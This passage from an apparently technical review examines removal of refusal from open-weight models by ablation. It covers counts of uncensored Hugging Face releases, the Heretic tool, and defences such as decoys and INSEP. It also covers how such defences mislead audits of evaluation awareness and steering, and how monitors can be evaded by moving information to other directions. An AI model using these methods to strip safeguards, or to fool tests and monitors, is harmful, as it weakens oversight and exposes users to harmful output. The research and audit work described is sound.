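The four designs leave an attacker with different options. With decoys and baits, the model still uses the original refusal direction, so an attacker could find it by measuring at the right place or after removing the false signal. Aliases move refusal to new directions, which a fresh estimate can partly recover. INSEP leaves little for any comparison of averages to find, but an attacker could search for directions by their effect on the model's answers, as Wollschläger and colleagues did. Brugere and colleagues did not test that attack.

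## Evidence from released models and published audits

Many people now publish copies of open-weight models with refusal removed, mostly on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models. Surveys of these copies show how widely people use ablation outside the laboratory, although they are less reliable at identifying the method used to make each copy than at counting the copies.

### Counting modified models

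*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched Hugging Face up to 9 September 2025 for words such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" and "abliterated" in models' names, tags and descriptions. Filtering out image generators and other models that don't write text left 8,608 repositories (pages that hold a model's files) from 1,303 accounts. These had 43.1 million recorded downloads, excluding 837 repositories with no figure. For comparison, one popular model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. Download counts overstate the number of users, because someone who runs a model on a newly rented computer usually has to download it again.

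The search terms included "roleplay" and "unlock", so the total may include models with their refusal training intact. It also misses modified models that aren't labelled as such. According to the abstract, the top 5% of accounts received over 60% of downloads, but according to the results section it was the top five accounts, which is a much stronger finding.

Sokhansanj also tested 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe prompts. On average, the modified models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the prompts and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. One unmodified DeepSeek model complied with 39%, so the other four averaged about 14%. About 3% of the modified models' answers were errors or nonsense, so most of these edits did not break the model. In January 2026 the journal published a two-page notice by Sokhansanj on the article, which is worth consulting before relying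 on these figures.

A newer census, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), covers January 2024 to early March 2026 and separates originals from copies. OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted 17,727 search results and labelled 12,360 repositories as related to removing safety training. Only 3,471 of these were original modified models, while 8,164 were compressed copies that run on ordinary computers. The rest were training datasets and blends of several models. Nobody checked GPT-5's labels against human judgement, but the result suggests that Sokhansanj's 8,608 repositories also contain far fewer than 8,608 separate modifications.

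Both surveys relied mainly on keywords. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) instead followed links between models and training data, and according to 10a Labs it identified about 11,000 uncensored models. This method can find models whose names don't suggest they are uncensored, but it depends on a classifier's predictions about them.

Defence trials usually report an attack's average performance, but that isn't enough to judge a defence when models can be copied. Someone who wants an uncensored model can download the most successful published result instead of repeating the attack.

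### How many modifications used ablation

Sokhansanj's survey does not separate ablated models from fine-tuned ones. Of the 20 modified models tested, 15 have "abliterated" in their names, and at least four of those were also fine-tuned. These proportions can't be extended to the other 8,588 models, because the selection favoured large, recent models from different families.

WYSU (2026), a US public radio station, reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. It also cited research finding that these outnumbered models whose safeguards people had removed in other ways. These figures count listings, so they may include many compressed copies.

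The 10a Labs census has better evidence on originals. Heretic, the automatic program that Gao and colleagues used to test Bait-and-Recover, first appears in the data in November 2025 and produced 54% of new originals in the first quarter of 2026. People published about 89 originals a month before its release and about 338 a month afterwards. Of all originals, 17% are recognisably abliterated but have no named tool, and 21% show no sign of abliteration.

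If Heretic's share stayed near 54% from November to early March, it produced about 820 of the 3,471 originals, or 24%. Adding the 17% with no named tool gives a rough estimate of 41% for ablation's share. The true share is probably higher, since this leaves out other named ablation tools and any ablated models among the unlabelled 21%.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* compared older and newer models and found that newer releases are not uniformly harder to strip of refusal. It also reports that Heretic 2.0, by default, optimises its edits directly instead of estimating a refusal direction. A defence that only misleads the estimate may offer little protection against such an attack.

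### From papers to released models

The evidence for decoys, refusal aliases, Bait-and-Recover and INSEP comes from papers in which researchers edited copies of models that other developers had released. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* also discusses such defences as research proposals and doesn't attribute one to a released model. A released model could still contain one without outsiders knowing, because a developer has little reason to announce a decoy, and outsiders who only compute a difference in means would have trouble recognising it.

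Tests of released models don't settle the question either. A team led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI examined 21 of the most popular open-weight models and could tamper with all of them, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. Any protection these models had was therefore insufficient, but a model with a decoy could also fail such a test if the attack retrains the model, because retraining doesn't require estimating a direction.

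Developers considering decoys should look at how they perform against the tools people use, such as Heretic, which searches over many possible edits. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites a test on Llama 3 8B in which decoys cut Heretic's success rate from 88.7% to 18%. Ordinary ablation succeeded only 1.8% of the time against the decoys, so Heretic's search recovered some of the harmful answers that ordinary ablation had missed.

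The paper cites another defence, decoy hardening, which lets an attacker remove refusal but makes most of the model's answers to hazardous requests false. Auditors would also need to know about this defence, because if they only counted compliant answers, they would rate the attack as successful even if the answers were useless.

### Contrastive directions in audits

Auditors also use the difference in means to find out what a model responds to. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes it as the most widely used way to compute a steering vector. A sensitivity audit changes a concept inside the model, such as a person's gender, and measures whether the model's decisions change.

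The paper also describes a weighted version of the calculation. Each prompt counts in proportion to its disparity score, the difference between the probabilities that the model's output gives to the two concepts. A prompt with a score of 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with a score of 0.1. This should reduce noise from neutral prompts, which hardly involve the concept, but it wouldn't remove a decoy. If the concept is refusal, the prompts that the model most clearly refuses get the largest weights, and a decoy is strongest on those prompts.

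Other audits test for evaluation awareness, which is when a model distinguishes a test from ordinary use. If the model also behaves better when it suspects a test, the results will be too favourable. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses a contrast set of 204 prompts, arranged in pairs with one prompt presenting an evaluation and the other deployment. At each layer, the experimenters averaged the differences in activations between paired prompts and scaled the result to a standard length. They used the resulting vector as a probe and concluded that larger models recognise tests less by a prompt's format and more by its context.

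Fixed token positions often landed on padding or on the end-of-text marker, so the researchers chose the position separately for each model and read the activation at the closing bracket after the selected answer. This is sensible, but it makes models of different sizes harder to compare, because if the chosen position happens to work better in larger models, the difference could look like an effect of size. Also, if the same answer letter always stands for "evaluation", the direction will partly encode that letter, as it did in the NormBank experiments.

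A mismatch in harmful content between the test prompts and the ordinary prompts could cause a more serious mistake. Suppose that half of the test prompts are harmful but only one in twenty of the ordinary prompts is. Suppose also that awareness of the test adds 3 units along one axis, and that each harmful prompt adds 4 units of refusal along another. The difference in means then contains 3 units of awareness and (0.5 − 0.05) × 4 = 1.8 units of refusal. An auditor who subtracts this vector to make the model act as if it were not being tested also weakens refusal. The model then answers more harmful requests, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that it behaves worse when it is unaware of being tested. Using the same request on both sides of each pair avoids this problem.

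An audit by steering also assumes that the model doesn't react to the steering itself. *Steering Awareness* (2025) tests whether a model can be made to report that someone has added a concept vector to its activations. It includes three controls:

- The experimenters added 50 random vectors per model, scaled to the same length as the concept vectors. The model should report no injection for these.
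- They added one concept while the question suggested another, and the model should name the concept they had actually added.
- They added one concept while the system prompt discussed another. Detection in this test was 70% at a low steering strength and 84% at a high one.

A model with this ability could detect an audit even after the auditor had suppressed every sign of a test in the prompt. These controls don't address whether any model would behave differently as a result.

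### The same calculation on a defended model

The audits described above did not target models with decoys, so what follows is an inference from how the estimator works. A difference in means computed on a defended model is the same whether an auditor or an attacker computes it, so the auditor would recover the decoy too.

In the toy model, the defended estimate is (4, 1, 20) for refusal, topic and the unused axis. If the auditor scales it to a length of 4 and adds it to a harmless request to see whether the model refuses, it adds only 0.8 units of refusal, compared with 3.9 for the estimate from the undefended model. The auditor could mistakenly conclude that refusal is hard to steer, because the scaled vector contains very little of it.

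A monitor that reads activations along d may detect harmful requests very well, because the decoy separates harmful from harmless prompts. But suppose a jailbreak lowers the refusal coordinate from 4 to 2. With the squared response that Muhamed and colleagues use, the decoy falls from about 20 to 4.6, and the monitor's reading falls by 76%, whereas it would fall by 47% on the undefended model. Someone who treats the reading as a measure of refusal would therefore overestimate how much the jailbreak had weakened refusal.

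The decoy could also distort audits that don't concern refusal. In the example with unequal shares of harmful prompts, a decoy of 20 units would add another 0.45 × 20 = 9 units to the evaluation-awareness direction, lowering that direction's cosine with the true awareness axis from 0.86 to 0.31. Steering with this direction at a standard length would hardly change the model's awareness of the test, and the auditor might conclude that awareness has no effect on behaviour.

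INSEP would cause the opposite error. An auditor comparing averages would find almost no difference between harmful and harmless prompts and might conclude that the model doesn't distinguish them. But Brugere and colleagues could still separate the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly along the whitened direction.

### Defences and accidents of training

Ordinary training can also move a representation or change what accompanies it, so a misleading direction isn't evidence that somebody meant to mislead. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites a 7-billion-parameter model in which adversarial safety training moved refusal to an earlier layer without spreading it over more dimensions. An auditor who kept measuring at the old layer could mistake this move for a loss of refusal. Training that penalises a model for a high monitor reading could have a similar effect, because the model can lower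 the reading by carrying the same information along another direction.

The defence trials provide evidence that a model's activations can change considerably while its ordinary behaviour stays nearly the same. Good behaviour after an update therefore doesn't show that a direction estimated before the update still measures the same thing.

An auditor who has only the final weights may be unable to tell whether a distortion is a deliberate defence or an accident. The developer knows whether it added a decoy and, if it did, can compute the direction on the model from before the edit. An accidental distortion may not come from a single edit, but the developer can follow the direction through saved versions of the model, as Labunets did for OLMo, and see when it stopped affecting refusal.

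### Checks an auditor can report

*SteerCheck* (2026) asks what controls an audit needs before it can credit an effect to a labelled direction. The most useful checks address different errors, and several of them would miss a decoy:

- Test the direction on prompts from another source, with different topics and formats. This can reveal that d depends on length or wording. A decoy would probably pass, because it responds to harmful prompts from any source.
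- Compare d with random vectors of the same length. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* also fixes the direction, layer, position and strength before testing any new assignment of answer letters, which prevents the experimenter from choosing whichever settings look best. If d detects a behaviour almost perfectly but steers it no better than random vectors do, it may be a decoy or merely a correlate.
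- Repeat the estimate at other layers and token positions. *SteerCheck* cites work in which changing only the source of the activations changed whether steering succeeded. A decoy confined to a few layers could also show up as a sudden turn in d, although directions may turn between layers for ordinary reasons.
- Ablate d and compute it again, since the second estimate may show refusal without the decoy.
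- Look for a direction by its effect on the model's answers, as Wollschläger and colleagues did, and compare it with d. A probe trained by logistic regression is a weaker check. It uses no averages, but it can still choose the decoy because the decoy separates the groups so well.
- Check the judge against people. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites a comparison in which keyword counts had an agreement of 0.37 with human labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. WildGuard, an automatic judge, reached 0.61.

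Developers can give outside auditors more direct evidence through confidential access to the model from before any defence was applied. The auditors could then compute d on both versions, measure how far it had turned, and test whether the original direction still controls refusal.
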